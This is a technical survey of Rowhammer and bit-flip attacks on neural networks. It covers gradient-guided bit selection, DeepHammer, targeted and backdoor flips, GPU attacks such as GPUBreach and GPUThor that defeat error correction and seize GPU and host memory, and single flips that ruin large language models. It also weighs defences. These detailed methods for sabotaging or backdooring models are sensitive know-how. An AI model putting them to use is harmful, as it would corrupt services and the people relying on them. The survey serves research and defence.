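Training a network means reducing its loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the desired ones. For each weight, training software computes a gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. The attacker computes the same gradients but uses them to increase the loss.

Flipping a bit changes a weight by a known amount, Δw. In an 8-bit network this is the bit's place value (128 for the top bit, then 64, 32 and so on) multiplied by the quantization step, with a plus or minus sign. The first-order estimate of the damage is the gradient multiplied by this change:

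ΔL ≈ (∂L/∂w) × Δw

The search discards flips with a negative estimate, because they would improve the network's answers. From the remaining flips, it tends to choose those of the top bit, which change a weight at least twice as much as flipping any other bit.

As an invented example, take a network with three weights in two layers, a quantization step of 0.002 and a current loss of 0.30.

| Weight | Layer | Stored integer | Gradient | Most harmful flip | Change in weight | Estimated rise in loss |
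|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0.05 | 1 | 25 | -2 | Top bit, 0 to 1 | -0.256 | 0.512 |
| B = 0.20 | 1 | 100 | 3 | Bit worth 16, 0 to 1 | +0.032 | 0.096 |
| C = -0.10 | 2 | -50 | 0.5 | Top bit, 1 to 0 | +0.256 | 0.128 |

B has the steepest gradient but is a poor target. The loss rises only if B increases, and flipping any of its large bits would decrease it. Setting the top bit would subtract 128, and the bits worth 64 and 32 are already 1. A is therefore the best candidate in layer 1, and C is the only one in layer 2.

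The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at its current rate, which is reasonable only for small changes to a weight. A change of 0.256 is larger than any of these weights. The search therefore flips A's bit, measures the real loss on a batch of images, restores the bit, and does the same for C. If the loss is 0.6 with A flipped and 0.9 with C flipped, the search keeps the flip in C, even though A had the higher estimate. It then recomputes the gradients for the damaged network and looks for the next bit. Each round needs only one measurement per layer, or about 20 for ResNet-18.

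For the ImageNet models, Rakin and colleagues used a batch of 256 images. They didn't need correct labels, because they treated the undamaged network's answers as correct. An attacker would therefore need suitable images but not the training data.

ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 69.8% to 0.1%. Over five trials per model, the median number of bit flips needed to push accuracy below 0.2% was 13 for ResNet-18, 17 for AlexNet, and 11 for both ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. Four 8-bit networks for CIFAR-10 needed 6 to 31 flips to fall below 11%, and storing the weights in 6 or 4 bits made no consistent difference.

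These counts are not minimums, because the search keeps the best single flip from each round and never undoes it. *Maximal Brain Damage* later reported that one sign flip was enough to ruin a ResNet-50, for which the 2019 search had used 11.

In one experiment, Rakin and colleagues confined the search to one layer at a time of a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10. Twenty flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, but twenty in the last layer left it at 84.6%. They explain that an early error grows as it passes through later layers.

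### Only the bits that the memory can flip

Rakin and colleagues simulated all of these faults and let the search choose any bit in the network. *DeepHammer*, by Yao and two of those researchers, then used Rowhammer to carry out the attack on a real machine. A physical attack cannot use a bit that no available memory cell can flip, and one such bit can make a set of 13 bits fail.

Yao and colleagues therefore profiled the memory first and gave the results to the search. The search still ranks the bits by gradient, but it accepts a bit only if some page of the profiled memory has a weak cell at the same position that flips in the required direction. Otherwise it moves on to the next bit in the ranking. It accepts at most one bit per page of weights and never uses the same memory location twice. Finding one complete set of bits took about two minutes.

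This works only because a network has many alternative sets of harmful bits. Yao and colleagues showed this by attacking VGG16 in simulation ten times, each time treating the bits found in earlier rounds as protected. The attack was about as damaging in the last round as in the first. But the restriction roughly doubled the number of flips DeepHammer needed compared with the unrestricted search, to 24 for ResNet-18 and 23 each for ResNet-34 and ResNet-50.

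An attacker can use flips in either direction here, whereas a floating-point weight becomes enormous only when a 0 changes to a 1. In the three sets of flips that Yao and colleagues list for VGG16, more than 70% change a 1 to a 0. They attribute this to the many weights that equal zero and so contain no 1s. The weights that matter most to the network's output are nonzero.

### Why extra flips reduced the damage

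More than 60% of the vulnerable pages on the test machine had at least two weak cells, so ordinary hammering would often have flipped bits that the search had not chosen. Because extra flips made the attack less effective, Yao and colleagues developed a more precise form of hammering that avoided flips in the other weak cells.

A possible explanation is that the search chooses each bit for its effect on a network that already contains the earlier flips. The complete set of flips pushes almost every input into one category. An unplanned flip can weaken that push, so the network classifies some inputs correctly again.

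Tol and colleagues, who planted a backdoor with Rowhammer, considered stray flips nearly harmless because a random change to a quantized weight has little effect. Their own results suggest that stray flips did a little harm. When the ten chosen bits in their ResNet-20 were flipped in software, the backdoor had a 94.62% success rate and the network had 91.24% clean accuracy. On real memory, where hammering added about four stray flips per targeted page, both figures were about two percentage points lower.

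### From 2 to 24 flips

Yao and colleagues tested 12 combinations of network and task, which they call 12 architectures, although VGG-11 appears twice. The tasks were recognising clothing (Fashion-MNIST), spoken commands, and objects in photographs (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet).

| Task | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Random guessing | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet | 90.20% | 10.00% | 10% | 3 |
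| Speech commands | VGG-11 | 96.36% | 3.43% | 8.33% | 5 |
| Speech commands | VGG-13 | 96.38% | 3.25% | 8.33% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 90.70% | 10.92% | 10% | 21 |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 84.40% | 10.46% | 10% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 89.40% | 10.27% | 10% | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 93.24% | 10.82% | 10% | 13 |
| ImageNet | SqueezeNet | 57.00% | 0.16% | 0.1% | 18 |
| ImageNet | MobileNet-V2 | 72.01% | 0.19% | 0.1% | 2 |
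| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 69.52% | 0.19% | 0.1% | 24 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 72.78% | 0.18% | 0.1% | 23 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 75.56% | 0.17% | 0.1% | 23 |

The table gives the accuracies the search predicts if every chosen bit flips. Yao and colleagues then flipped the bits by hammering, and report that every attack succeeded in under ten minutes. For VGG-16 they tried three sets, of 13, 18 and 20 bits. Hammering took 66, 82 and 96 seconds respectively, and accuracy fell to just under 11% each time.

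The two speech networks ended up less accurate than random guessing. This can happen when a network gives nearly every input the same answer, because its accuracy then roughly equals that category's share of the test recordings, which may be less than one in twelve.

The number of flips needed depended more on the network's design than on its size. Yao and colleagues suggest that the ResNets needed more flips because they have residual connections, which carry a signal around a layer as well as through it. MobileNet-V2, designed for phones, needed only two. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *ZeBRA*, found in simulation that one flip could be enough for the same design. Many of MobileNet-V2's layers process each channel of the signal separately, and the layer that follows mixes all the channels. One corrupted weight can fill a single channel with extreme values, which the next layer then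 spreads to every output.

The location of the harmful bits is less clear. In VGG-16, about half of the 13 were in the early layers, which fits the 2019 finding that errors in early layers grow. In the CIFAR-10 version of VGG-11, all three were in the last three layers. Yao and colleagues conclude that both early and late layers are vulnerable, the late ones because they affect the output directly.

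### What DeepHammer required

The hammering took minutes, but it depended on a good deal of preparation and access.

| What the attacker needs | In the experiment |
|---|---|
| The model's architecture and weights | Fully known |
| Sample inputs | One batch of test data |
| Co-location | An ordinary program, without administrator rights, on the machine running the model |
| The victim's weight file | Read-only access |
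| The layout of the memory | Already worked out in earlier research |
| A memory profile | About 5 hours for each of a module's 16 banks |
| Free memory during placement | About 12% of the machine's total |

An attacker can download a public model's weights, and researchers have extracted private ones by measuring power use, electromagnetic emissions or processor activity. But Yao and colleagues accept that an attacker won't always know the weights.

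The attacker needs read access to the file to influence where in memory its shared cached copy goes. If the operator lets only the service's own account read the file, this placement method fails, even if the attacker has downloaded an identical model elsewhere.

The model also ran on the machine's main processor rather than on a separate GPU, so flips in main memory affected it directly.

The test machine had unusually weak memory, with about 600,000 flippable cells. To test how much this mattered, Yao and colleagues reran the search on CIFAR-10 networks with random samples of those cells. With 1% of the cells, the search still reached its target for AlexNet, VGG-11 and VGG-16, but left ResNet-20 at 15.75% accuracy. With 0.1%, or about 600 cells, it succeeded against AlexNet and VGG-11 but failed against VGG-16 and ResNet-20. ResNet-20 is hard to attack on better memory because its weights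 fill only about 70 pages, which leaves few places to find a match.

### Replacing the sample images

The 2019 search can run without labels, but it still needs real images of the kind the network was trained on, which may be hard to get if they are medical scans, for example. Park and colleagues removed this requirement by making synthetic images from the model itself. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which store the mean and standard deviation of the signals that passed through them in training. Park and colleagues start with random noise and adjust it until it produces similar statistics in each of these layers and the network assigns it to a chosen category. The resulting images look nothing like photographs, but the search can use them to compute its gradients.

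For comparison, Park and colleagues ran the 2019 search 50 times on each network, with a different batch of 64 real images each time. Its results varied widely. On the CIFAR-10 networks, 26% of the runs had not succeeded after 50 flips. The search needed 30.3 flips on average for the 8-bit ResNet-20, whereas Rakin and colleagues needed 7 to 17 in five trials with larger batches. With synthetic images the average was 10.5, and no run failed. On ImageNet the two methods were closer, at 8.1 and 7.2 flips for ResNet-18.

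Park and colleagues still used real images in those tests to decide when the network had failed. When they used synthetic images for that as well, the search tended to stop too early, leaving ResNet-50 with an average accuracy of 12.3%, which is far above guessing but still too low for practical use. All of these results come from simulated faults, and the attacker still has to know the weights.

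### Choosing the wrong answer

DeepHammer makes a network assign nearly all inputs to one category. Yao and colleagues did not at first control which category, but they found that it depended on the images used to search for bits to flip. When they used only images from one CIFAR-10 category, 18 bit flips made ResNet-20 assign 99.63% of all test images to that category.

In *T-BFA*, Rakin, He and colleagues (2020) turned this into a method by changing the search objective. The search reduces the loss for an answer the attacker chooses, instead of increasing the loss for the correct answers. One version sends every input to the chosen category. Another sends images from one category to the chosen category, without regard to the effect on other images. A stealthy version also penalises changes that disrupt the classification of the other categories.

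In simulation, the stealthy version needed about 27 bit flips to make ResNet-18 label hens as geese. It succeeded on all the test images of hens, but there were only 25. Overall accuracy fell from 69% to 59%, so an operator who monitored accuracy would probably notice. MobileNet-V2's accuracy fell further, from 72% to 34%. Rakin and colleagues suggest that a small network has too little spare capacity to learn the error and keep its other answers intact.

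They also ran each version once with Rowhammer, on a DDR3 machine like DeepHammer's. Two flips made ResNet-20 assign 88.9% of all images to one category. Eleven flips made MobileNet-V2 label 96.8% of hens as geese, but its overall accuracy fell to 2.2%. The stealthy version worked best on VGG-11, where two flips redirected 98.6% of the images in one CIFAR-10 category and left accuracy on the others at 80.6%, compared with 91.6% before the attack.

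In *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021) tried to make a network assign a single image to a chosen wrong category. They changed only the last-layer weights that feed the scores of the correct and chosen categories. In an 8-bit ResNet-18, the attack always succeeded, took 7.37 bit flips on average, and lowered accuracy on other images by only 0.09%.

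This attack is as well hidden as any of its kind, but it is probably very hard to carry out. Bai and colleagues assume an attacker who can flip any bit in memory. In ResNet-18, each category's score depends on 512 one-byte weights in the last layer. The weights for two categories therefore lie in at most four memory pages, so an attacker would usually need to flip several chosen bits in the same page. Tol and colleagues had calculated that an attacker can rarely flip even two required bits in one page.

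### What a backdoor costs

Tol and colleagues designed their backdoor around the limit of one flip per page. They divide the network's weights into one group per planned flip, each covering at least one full page, and the search changes one weight in each group. They then reduce each change to a single bit. While choosing the weights, the method also adjusts the trigger pattern so that fewer flips are needed. The trigger is a square in the corner that covers about a tenth of the image.

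This works well on small networks but takes many more flips on ImageNet. The backdoor in ResNet-50 took 1,475 flips, whereas DeepHammer destroyed the same design with 23. The backdoor responded to 96.2% of triggered images, but clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 68.9%. In ResNet-34, 1,463 flips produced a backdoor that responded to only 71.4% of triggered images. A backdoor has to preserve the network's other answers, and the attacker has to place a separate memory page correctly for every flip, so attacks that need fewer flips are much more plausible.

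### The objection that real attacks lag behind

*Are We Susceptible to Rowhammer?* (2020) examined the danger to cloud providers and described "a large gap" between laboratory exploits and attacks in the wild. It found no evidence of a Rowhammer attack in practice, though it called the threat unclear rather than negligible.

In *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, Sadi, Talukder and colleagues (2021) argued that bit-flip attacks are hard to carry out in real time because they require so much knowledge of a network's architecture and parameters. They instead proposed malware that adds a fixed noise pattern to every image as the hardware processes it. That attack works without knowledge of the model, but the malware needs administrator rights, which DeepHammer does not need.

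DeepHammer addresses part of this, because an attacker can study a public model and choose the bits in advance, leaving only minutes of work on the victim's machine. Attacks have also come to require less knowledge since 2021. Park and colleagues needed no real images, and in 2026 Abumandour and colleagues presented attacks on quantized networks that don't require knowing the parameters.

The physical conditions are a more serious obstacle. DeepHammer requires a machine that runs the model on its main processor and lets other users run programs and read the weight file. A shared university server might qualify. A commercial service that runs its models on separate GPUs would not, and a cloud customer in one virtual machine can't normally open files in another. The attacker must also profile that machine's memory beforehand, which at five hours per bank would take more than three days for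 a full module.

DeepHammer and the physical tests in *T-BFA* also used similar machines, with a processor design from 2012 and DDR3 memory. In *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks*, Heckel, Weissteiner and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to test more memory modules, replicate one another's experiments, and distinguish attacks under real-world conditions from theoretical ones. By those standards, DeepHammer proves that the attack is possible but provides little evidence of how many machines are vulnerable.

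The age of the memory is a weaker objection than it was in 2020, because Tol and colleagues planted their backdoor on DDR4 despite its built-in defence. They found flippable cells in all six DDR4 chips they profiled.

It is less clear whether the attack would work on DDR5. According to *GPUThor*, attackers have defeated the built-in defence on some chips, so bit flips are still possible. In DeepHammer's sampling experiment, about 600 weak cells were enough to ruin two large networks, so even a fairly resistant module might have enough. A backdoor that needs more than a thousand flips would require far weaker memory. An attacker on DDR5 would still have to profile the module and place the weights, and a flip somewhere in a chip shows only that the last step, flipping the bits, can work. The row counters added to the standard in 2024 could prevent even that step once commercial systems use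 them.

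## Error-correcting memory and control of the GPU: GPUBreach and GPUThor

The eight bit flips in GPUHammer were so far apart that the card's error-correcting code would have repaired all of them. In response, NVIDIA advised customers to switch error correction on. The same University of Toronto group later developed two more powerful attacks. GPUBreach, presented in May 2026, used a bit flip to gain control of the GPU's whole memory, though only with error correction off. GPUThor, which followed in August, flipped so many bits that some were close enough together to defeat the code.

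### One, two and three flips in a 16-byte word

An error-correcting code adds extra bits, called check bits, to the data. Each check bit records whether a particular group of bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s. When the GPU reads the data, it counts the 1s in each group again and compares the result with the check bit. Every bit belongs to a different combination of groups, so the GPU can identify a flipped bit by which groups no longer match.

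A toy version has seven positions and three groups, numbered 1, 2 and 4. A position belongs to the groups whose numbers add up to its own number, so position 3 is in groups 1 and 2, position 5 is in groups 1 and 4, and position 7 is in all three. One more check bit covers the whole word.

| Flipped positions | Groups that fail | Check on the whole word | Response | Wrong bits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
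| 5 | 1 and 4 | Fails | Flips position 5 back | 0 |
| 3 and 5 | 2 and 4 | Passes | Reports an error that it can't correct | 2 |
| 3, 5 and 7 | 1 | Fails | Flips position 1, which was correct | 4 |

After two flips, some groups fail but the whole word passes, which can't happen after a single flip. Three flips produce the same result as one flip in position 1, so correcting that position adds a fourth error.

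NVIDIA doesn't publish the error-correcting code its GPUs use. Lin and colleagues provoked errors on an A6000 and inferred that the card stores one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, which can hold eight FP16 weights. If one bit flips, the GPU repairs it, adds one to a count of corrected errors and carries on. If two flip, the GPU stops every running program and can't be used again until it is fully reset. If three flip, the GPU can change a fourth bit, count the event as a corrected error and keep running on the wrong data, which is known as silent data corruption.

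The inferred layout can't be exactly right, because one check byte is slightly too small to correct every single flip and detect every double flip in 16 bytes. Eight check bits allow 256 combinations of passes and failures. One combination means no error, and 136 must identify the single flips (in 128 data bits and 8 check bits). The 135 double flips that include any given bit need another 135 combinations, for a total of 272. Either the real code differs somewhat from this layout, or it treats some double flips as single ones and silently corrupts the data in those cases too.

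One flip therefore does no harm to a model, two take the service offline, and three can alter the weights without warning. Even then the damage may be slight, because only eight of the 128 data bits are top exponent bits. If the four wrong bits fall at random, the chance that at least one is a top exponent bit is a little under a quarter.

The check bytes take up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 of the A6000's 48 gigabytes, and error correction slows some programs by up to 10%. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, NVIDIA's advice of July 2025 covered workstation and data-centre GPUs from the Volta generation to Blackwell. Some of the newest GPUs also have a separate, always-on error-correcting code inside the memory chips.

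Cloud customers may not be able to follow this advice. *GPUBreach* reports that two cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with error correction off by default. Lin and colleagues later rented an A4000, an A4500 and an A5000 from a provider that gave them no way to turn it on.

### From one flip to all of the GPU's memory

In GPUHammer, the attacker could damage only weights stored in weak memory cells. GPUBreach removes that restriction by attacking the GPU's page tables instead of the model.

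A program on a GPU uses virtual addresses, which a page table translates into physical memory locations. This translation keeps one user's program out of another's memory. NVIDIA GPUs store the page tables in the same memory as everything else, so Rowhammer can flip bits in them. A flip in the right part of an entry makes one of the attacker's virtual addresses map to a different physical location. In *GPUBreach*, that location held another of the attacker's page tables. The attacker's program could then edit that table with ordinary writes and give itself access to any location in GPU memory.

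After that first flip, the attacker no longer needs Rowhammer or suitably placed weak cells and can set any weight to any value. The ResNet-50 backdoor that Tol and colleagues designed would take 1,475 ordinary writes instead of as many separately placed flips. The 2017 gradient descent attack, which changes about a thousand weights, would also become feasible.

*GPUBreach* tested neither of these, but it copied the weights of a large language model from a running server, which shows that the attacker can read memory as well as write to it. A white-box attacker would therefore not need to obtain the model in advance.

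The attack still needs luck for the first flip, which has to fall in a usable part of a page table entry. Lin and colleagues later timed the whole attack on an A6000. It took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's hammering method, nearly all of it spent looking for a suitable flip, and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's.

The attacker needs only permission to run ordinary programs on the GPU. *GPUBreach* demonstrated the bit flips and the takeover on a real A6000 with error correction off.

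### One altered instruction

In its attack on neural networks, *GPUBreach* altered the code that multiplies the weights and left the weights unchanged. PyTorch uses cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, whose instructions stay in GPU memory while a model runs. The attack disabled one branch instruction, which determines what code runs next. The same change ruined all five ImageNet classifiers tested.

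| Model | Change in running time | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | -6.6% | 80.3% | 0.1% |
| DenseNet161 | -2.9% | 77.2% | 0.1% |
| VGG16 | -4.3% | 72.2% | 0.1% |
| InceptionV3 | -6.6% | 69.9% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet | +1.3% | 56.7% | 0.1% |

These accuracies are at the level of random guessing and almost identical to those in GPUHammer. The models kept running and still output valid categories.

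Few instructions have this effect. The library code contained 5,436 branch instructions, and in 1,000 trials that each altered one at random, none harmed every model. The researchers identified the critical instruction beforehand in under two hours, using only AlexNet, and altering it also harmed the other four networks. An attacker would need to know which versions of PyTorch and cuBLAS the victim runs, but nothing about the model itself. Quantizing a model or keeping its weights secret would therefore not rule out this kind of attack, although the experiment covered only these five image classifiers.

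*GPUBreach* describes the attack as stealthier than corrupting weights. Its cause is harder to find, because a checksum on the weights wouldn't detect it and users can't normally inspect the code on the GPU. But the effect is just as conspicuous, since a classifier with 0.1% accuracy gets nearly every picture wrong. A change that lowered accuracy by a few percentage points would be more likely to escape notice, but the researchers chose the instruction that did the most harm. The experiment assumed a long-running process, so the damage would probably end when the service restarted and loaded a clean copy of the library.

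### GDDRHammer, GeForge and access to the host

Two other groups developed similar attacks at the same time, and The Hacker News (2026) reported on all three attacks together in April. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu and colleagues, reports flips on 16 of 17 A6000 cards but on none of eight newer RTX 6000 Ada cards. The vulnerable cards had between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte. On one card, 347 of 379 flips changed a 0 to a 1, which can make a floating-point weight enormous. *GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, reports more than 1,100 flips on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card, so the problem isn't confined to workstation models.

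Both groups corrupted page tables to control the GPU's memory, then accessed the host computer's main memory. A GPU can read and write main memory directly, but a hardware unit called the IOMMU can restrict it to permitted areas. GDDRHammer and GeForge reached the rest of main memory only with the IOMMU off. Hu and colleagues needed an average of 63 seconds over 100 trials, starting from a flip they had already found. *GPUBreach* gained full administrator rights with the IOMMU on by exploiting faults in NVIDIA's driver, which trusted data that the GPU had written into permitted areas.

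An attacker with administrator rights on the host could make damage to a model last longer by editing the weight file on disk. A restart would then load the altered weights instead of clearing the damage. The experiments did not include this step. Hu and colleagues' demonstration targeted a secret value that a test program had stored in main memory.

### Enough flips to fall in pairs

Error correction stopped all of these attacks because the flips were too sparse for two to fall in the same 16-byte word. *GPUThor*, by Lin and colleagues, introduced a more intense form of hammering and tested it on four memory banks of each of four cards, with error correction off.

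| GPU | Flips per gigabyte | Words with two flips | Words with three flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

The flip counts are 500 to 23,500 times those of the earlier GPU attacks. Error correction would have repaired more than 99% of the flips, because each was the only one in its word, but it could not have repaired the 387 double flips or the two triple flips.

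The number of double flips is close to what chance alone would produce. If n flips fall at random among W words, the expected number of words with two flips is about n²/2W. An A6000 bank contains about 8.4 million 16-byte words, and GPUThor flipped an average of 14,311 bits per bank, so the expected number of double flips per bank is about 12, compared with an observed average of 13.

The number of double flips therefore grows roughly with the square of the total number of flips, and the number of triple flips with the cube. With GPUHammer's two flips per bank, the chance that both would fall in the same word was about one in eight million. If a future method doubled GPUThor's flip count, it would produce about four times as many double flips and eight times as many triple flips. Error correction gives substantial protection against weak hammering but much less against stronger attacks.

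### An A6000 with error correction on

Lin and colleagues could test error correction only on the A6000, because they owned it and rented the other three cards. Hammering four banks caused 94 uncorrectable errors, about one an hour, and one silent corruption. From the flip counts, they estimate that the A5000 would have an uncorrectable error every 20 minutes.

Each uncorrectable error ends every program on the card, including other users' programs. Cloud machines take about 0.3 hours to recover, so an attacker who kept hammering could make the card unavailable for around 5.5 hours a day. The GPU also replaces the damaged row with a spare after each error. A bank has eight spare rows, and after a ninth error the card reports a failure that qualifies it for replacement under NVIDIA's warranty policy. The A6000 reached this point within 18 hours.

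These results suggest that it would be hard to degrade a model by flipping bits in its weights on an A6000 with error correction on. An attacker who hammered at random would crash the GPU dozens of times for each silent change, and the chance that a silent change included a top exponent bit would be under a quarter. Lin and colleagues did not degrade any model's weights under error correction. Their attack on availability is far more practical. For a service's operator, an hourly crash may be nearly as bad as wrong answers, though it is much easier to notice.

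An attacker needs only one suitable error in a page table to take over the machine, and the researchers took one over with error correction on. The silent corruption was suitable, as were 26 of the 94 uncorrectable errors. The silent corruption left the attacker's program running with access to all of the GPU's memory, and led to administrator rights on the host even with the IOMMU on. After an uncorrectable error, the GPU takes about ten milliseconds to stop its programs, which was long enough to take control of a host with its IOMMU off. Finding suitable errors took four days, and the attack then gained access to memory in under two minutes.

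Some accounts overstate this result, including The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, which reports that the takeover worked on all four cards with error correction on. Only the A6000 was tested that way. The attacker was also the card's only user, so the experiment shows that an ordinary program can take over the machine it runs on, but not that one customer can attack another on a shared GPU.

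In principle, an attacker who gained access through a silent error could rewrite weights or library code, as in GPUBreach. Error correction no longer rules out such tampering, but Lin and colleagues did not attempt it.

### The cards that showed no flips

Lin and colleagues also hammered one gigabyte of memory on each of several other cards and found no bit flips. These included the A30, a server card with HBM2 memory; the RTX 4090, which uses GDDR6X; and newer GDDR6 cards such as the L4 and L40. They found none on the A10 or a laptop version of the RTX 3080 either, even though both use GDDR6 and belong to the same generation as the vulnerable cards. A card's memory type and age therefore don't fully predict whether it is vulnerable. The researchers suggest that the cards' built-in defences may differ, and that a more sophisticated method might still flip bits on them.

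When an uncorrectable error occurs, server GPUs from the A100 onwards can stop only the affected program, so it is harder for one user to crash everyone else's work. Their error correction still can't reliably recognise a triple flip. Lin and colleagues therefore warn that a takeover through silent corruption could work on such cards, but someone would first have to flip bits in the cards' memory.

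### NVIDIA's August 2026 notice

NVIDIA issued a new security notice on 21 August 2026, a few days before Lin and colleagues released their paper. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing capacity among research institutions, summarised the notice for its members. NVIDIA still recommends error correction, but now together with the IOMMU, and advises operators to watch for memory errors, unexpected resets and retired rows. It also suggests using data-centre products for work that needs higher assurance and reviewing who shares each GPU. OSG writes that error correction "should not be treated as a complete mitigation by itself" and that a driver update can't fully solve a hardware problem.

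According to OSG, NVIDIA believes a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route from the GPU to the host. The evidence supports this for GDDRHammer, GeForge and the takeovers that used uncorrectable errors. The evidence is weaker for *GPUBreach* and the takeover by silent corruption, which both succeeded with the IOMMU on. Better checks in the driver could close that route. An IOMMU protects only main memory, not weights or library code in the GPU's own memory, so an operator worried about a sabotaged model can't rely on it.

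Monitoring is likely to catch most attempts, because single flips far outnumber the others and an attacker looking for a triple flip would normally cause many corrected errors first. Lin and colleagues note that a sudden rise in corrected errors or retired rows can reveal an attack. However, the GPU retires rows only after errors that it detects as uncorrectable, so silent corruption doesn't cause a row to be retired and is counted as an ordinary corrected error. The corrected-error count also becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising, so operators need to respond while it is rising. A steady count later doesn't mean that the errors have ended. Lin and colleagues have not tested how well such monitoring would work in practice.

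### Stronger codes and row counters

With a stronger code, an attacker would need to flip more bits in one word. Lin and colleagues mention Chipkill, a code used in servers that can recover data even when a whole memory chip fails. Chipkill would need more check bits and more memory traffic, and many operators already leave the weaker code off on these cards to save 6% of the memory.

Newer memory chips also have error-correcting codes built in. Hu and colleagues describe the code in HBM3, which adds 32 check bits to each 272-bit word. Such codes hide isolated flips from attackers as well as from users, but researchers have carried out a Rowhammer attack on DDR5 memory with a code of this kind. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend error correction only as a stopgap.

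Other defences try to prevent the flips. Refresh management, which is part of the GDDR6 standard, counts how often a program activates rows in each bank and makes the memory controller pause for extra refreshes when the count gets too high. Per-row activation counting, added to DDR5 in 2024, is more precise because it identifies the row under attack. On most of Hu and colleagues' A6000 cards, the median weak cell flipped after about 11,000 activations. If the memory refreshed the neighbouring rows well before any row reached the number of activations needed to flip the weakest cells, hammering would cause no flips for the code to correct.

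A defence in a memory standard protects users only once manufacturers implement it. Hu and colleagues cite research showing that processors with DDR5 memory don't issue refresh management commands, even when the memory supports them. Some GDDR6X chips do appear to use refresh management, and Lin and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason they found no bit flips on the RTX 4090. Owners of an A6000 can't add row counters to its memory chips, so they would have to replace the card to get that protection.

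To block the takeover sooner, *GPUBreach* proposes that the driver keep page tables physically separate from memory that users control, so that an attacker can't hammer the rows beside them. It also proposes attaching an authentication code to page table entries, so that the GPU could detect an altered entry before using it. These measures would restore the separation between programs, but they wouldn't protect the weights from direct bit flips, so an A6000 with error correction off would remain vulnerable to the original GPUHammer attack.

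## Bit flips in large language models, and attacks that need less knowledge

VGG16, the largest classifier that Lin and colleagues ruined in GPUHammer, has 138 million weights. Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model, has nearly sixty times as many. Experiments since 2024 show that networks with billions of weights tolerate a few random errors, but one to three well-chosen bit flips have made models with 8 billion weights or more produce nonsense. Researchers simulated nearly all of these flips.

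### A few weights with very large inputs

In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv tested the effect of random errors by flipping the sign bits of 100 random weights in the early layers of Nemotron Nano, a language model with 8 billion weights. The model's score on 50 mathematics problems fell only from 94% to 92%.

Larger models do seem to withstand widespread damage better. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, report that 5,000 flips reduced a model with 1.5 billion weights to 4.8% accuracy, while a model with 70 billion still scored 58.4%. But 5,000 flips affect at most one weight in 300,000 in the smaller model and one in 14 million in the larger, so the larger model also had proportionally fewer flips.

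An attacker who chooses which weight to flip can do far more harm, because the effect of a changed weight depends on its input. If a flip changes an 8-bit weight by 0.256, the unit's sum shifts by 0.256 when the input is 1 and by 128 when the input is 500. Most signals inside a language model are small, but a few, called outlier activations, are extremely large. Flipping a weight that multiplies one of them can cause a large error, and adding billions of weights elsewhere in the model doesn't make that error any smaller.

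The error can then spread, because later layers process the damaged signal and the model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using each token as input for the next. Galil and colleagues suggest that this repetition explains why random sign flips did slightly more harm to language models than to image classifiers. They also attacked small and large versions of five image classifier designs and found no clear relation between a model's size and its vulnerability.

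### What size costs the attacker

Finding which bits to flip is harder in a larger model. An 8-bit model with 8 billion weights has 64 billion weight bits, and testing each for one second would take about 2,000 years.

The gradient methods used on image classifiers avoid testing every bit, but they need a lot of memory. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that computing gradients for Llama 3 8B takes about 68 gigabytes: 16 for the weights, 32 for the gradients and 20 for intermediate signals. For Llama 2 13B, the total is about 108 gigabytes, more than most single GPUs have.

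Ranking the bits also takes time. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) report in *TFL* that a simple ranking of every possible flip in Qwen3-8B could take months. They instead sort each layer's weights by gradient and calculate an upper limit on the harm the next weight could do. Once this limit falls below the harm from the weakest candidate already found, they skip the rest of the layer. Ranking the whole model then takes about two and a half minutes. Choosing one flip takes a total of about eight minutes, most of it spent testing candidates.

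These costs do little to protect a public model, because an attacker can run the search once on rented hardware and use the result against any service that runs the same file.

### From three flips to one

*AttentionBreaker* (Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) narrows the search to the most sensitive weights and then uses an evolutionary method. It starts with many candidate sets of bits, keeps the most effective, and combines and randomly alters them to produce new candidates. It can find bits that do little harm alone but a great deal together, which a search that chooses one bit at a time can miss.

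In simulation, flipping three bits in an 8-bit Llama 3 8B Instruct reduced its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 67.3% to 0%. The model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts ordinary text, rose by a factor of about 100,000. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so a score of 0% suggests that the model no longer gave recognisable answers. Other researchers score the test by checking which of the four options the model assigns the highest probability, so even a ruined model gets about 25%. Models that score 0% in one paper and 25% in another can therefore be equally useless.

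An earlier paper by Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, *SBFA* (2025), reports that a single simulated bit flip brought several language models close to zero accuracy. The harmful bits were spread across many layers and types of weight, and a flip found using one task also damaged performance on others.

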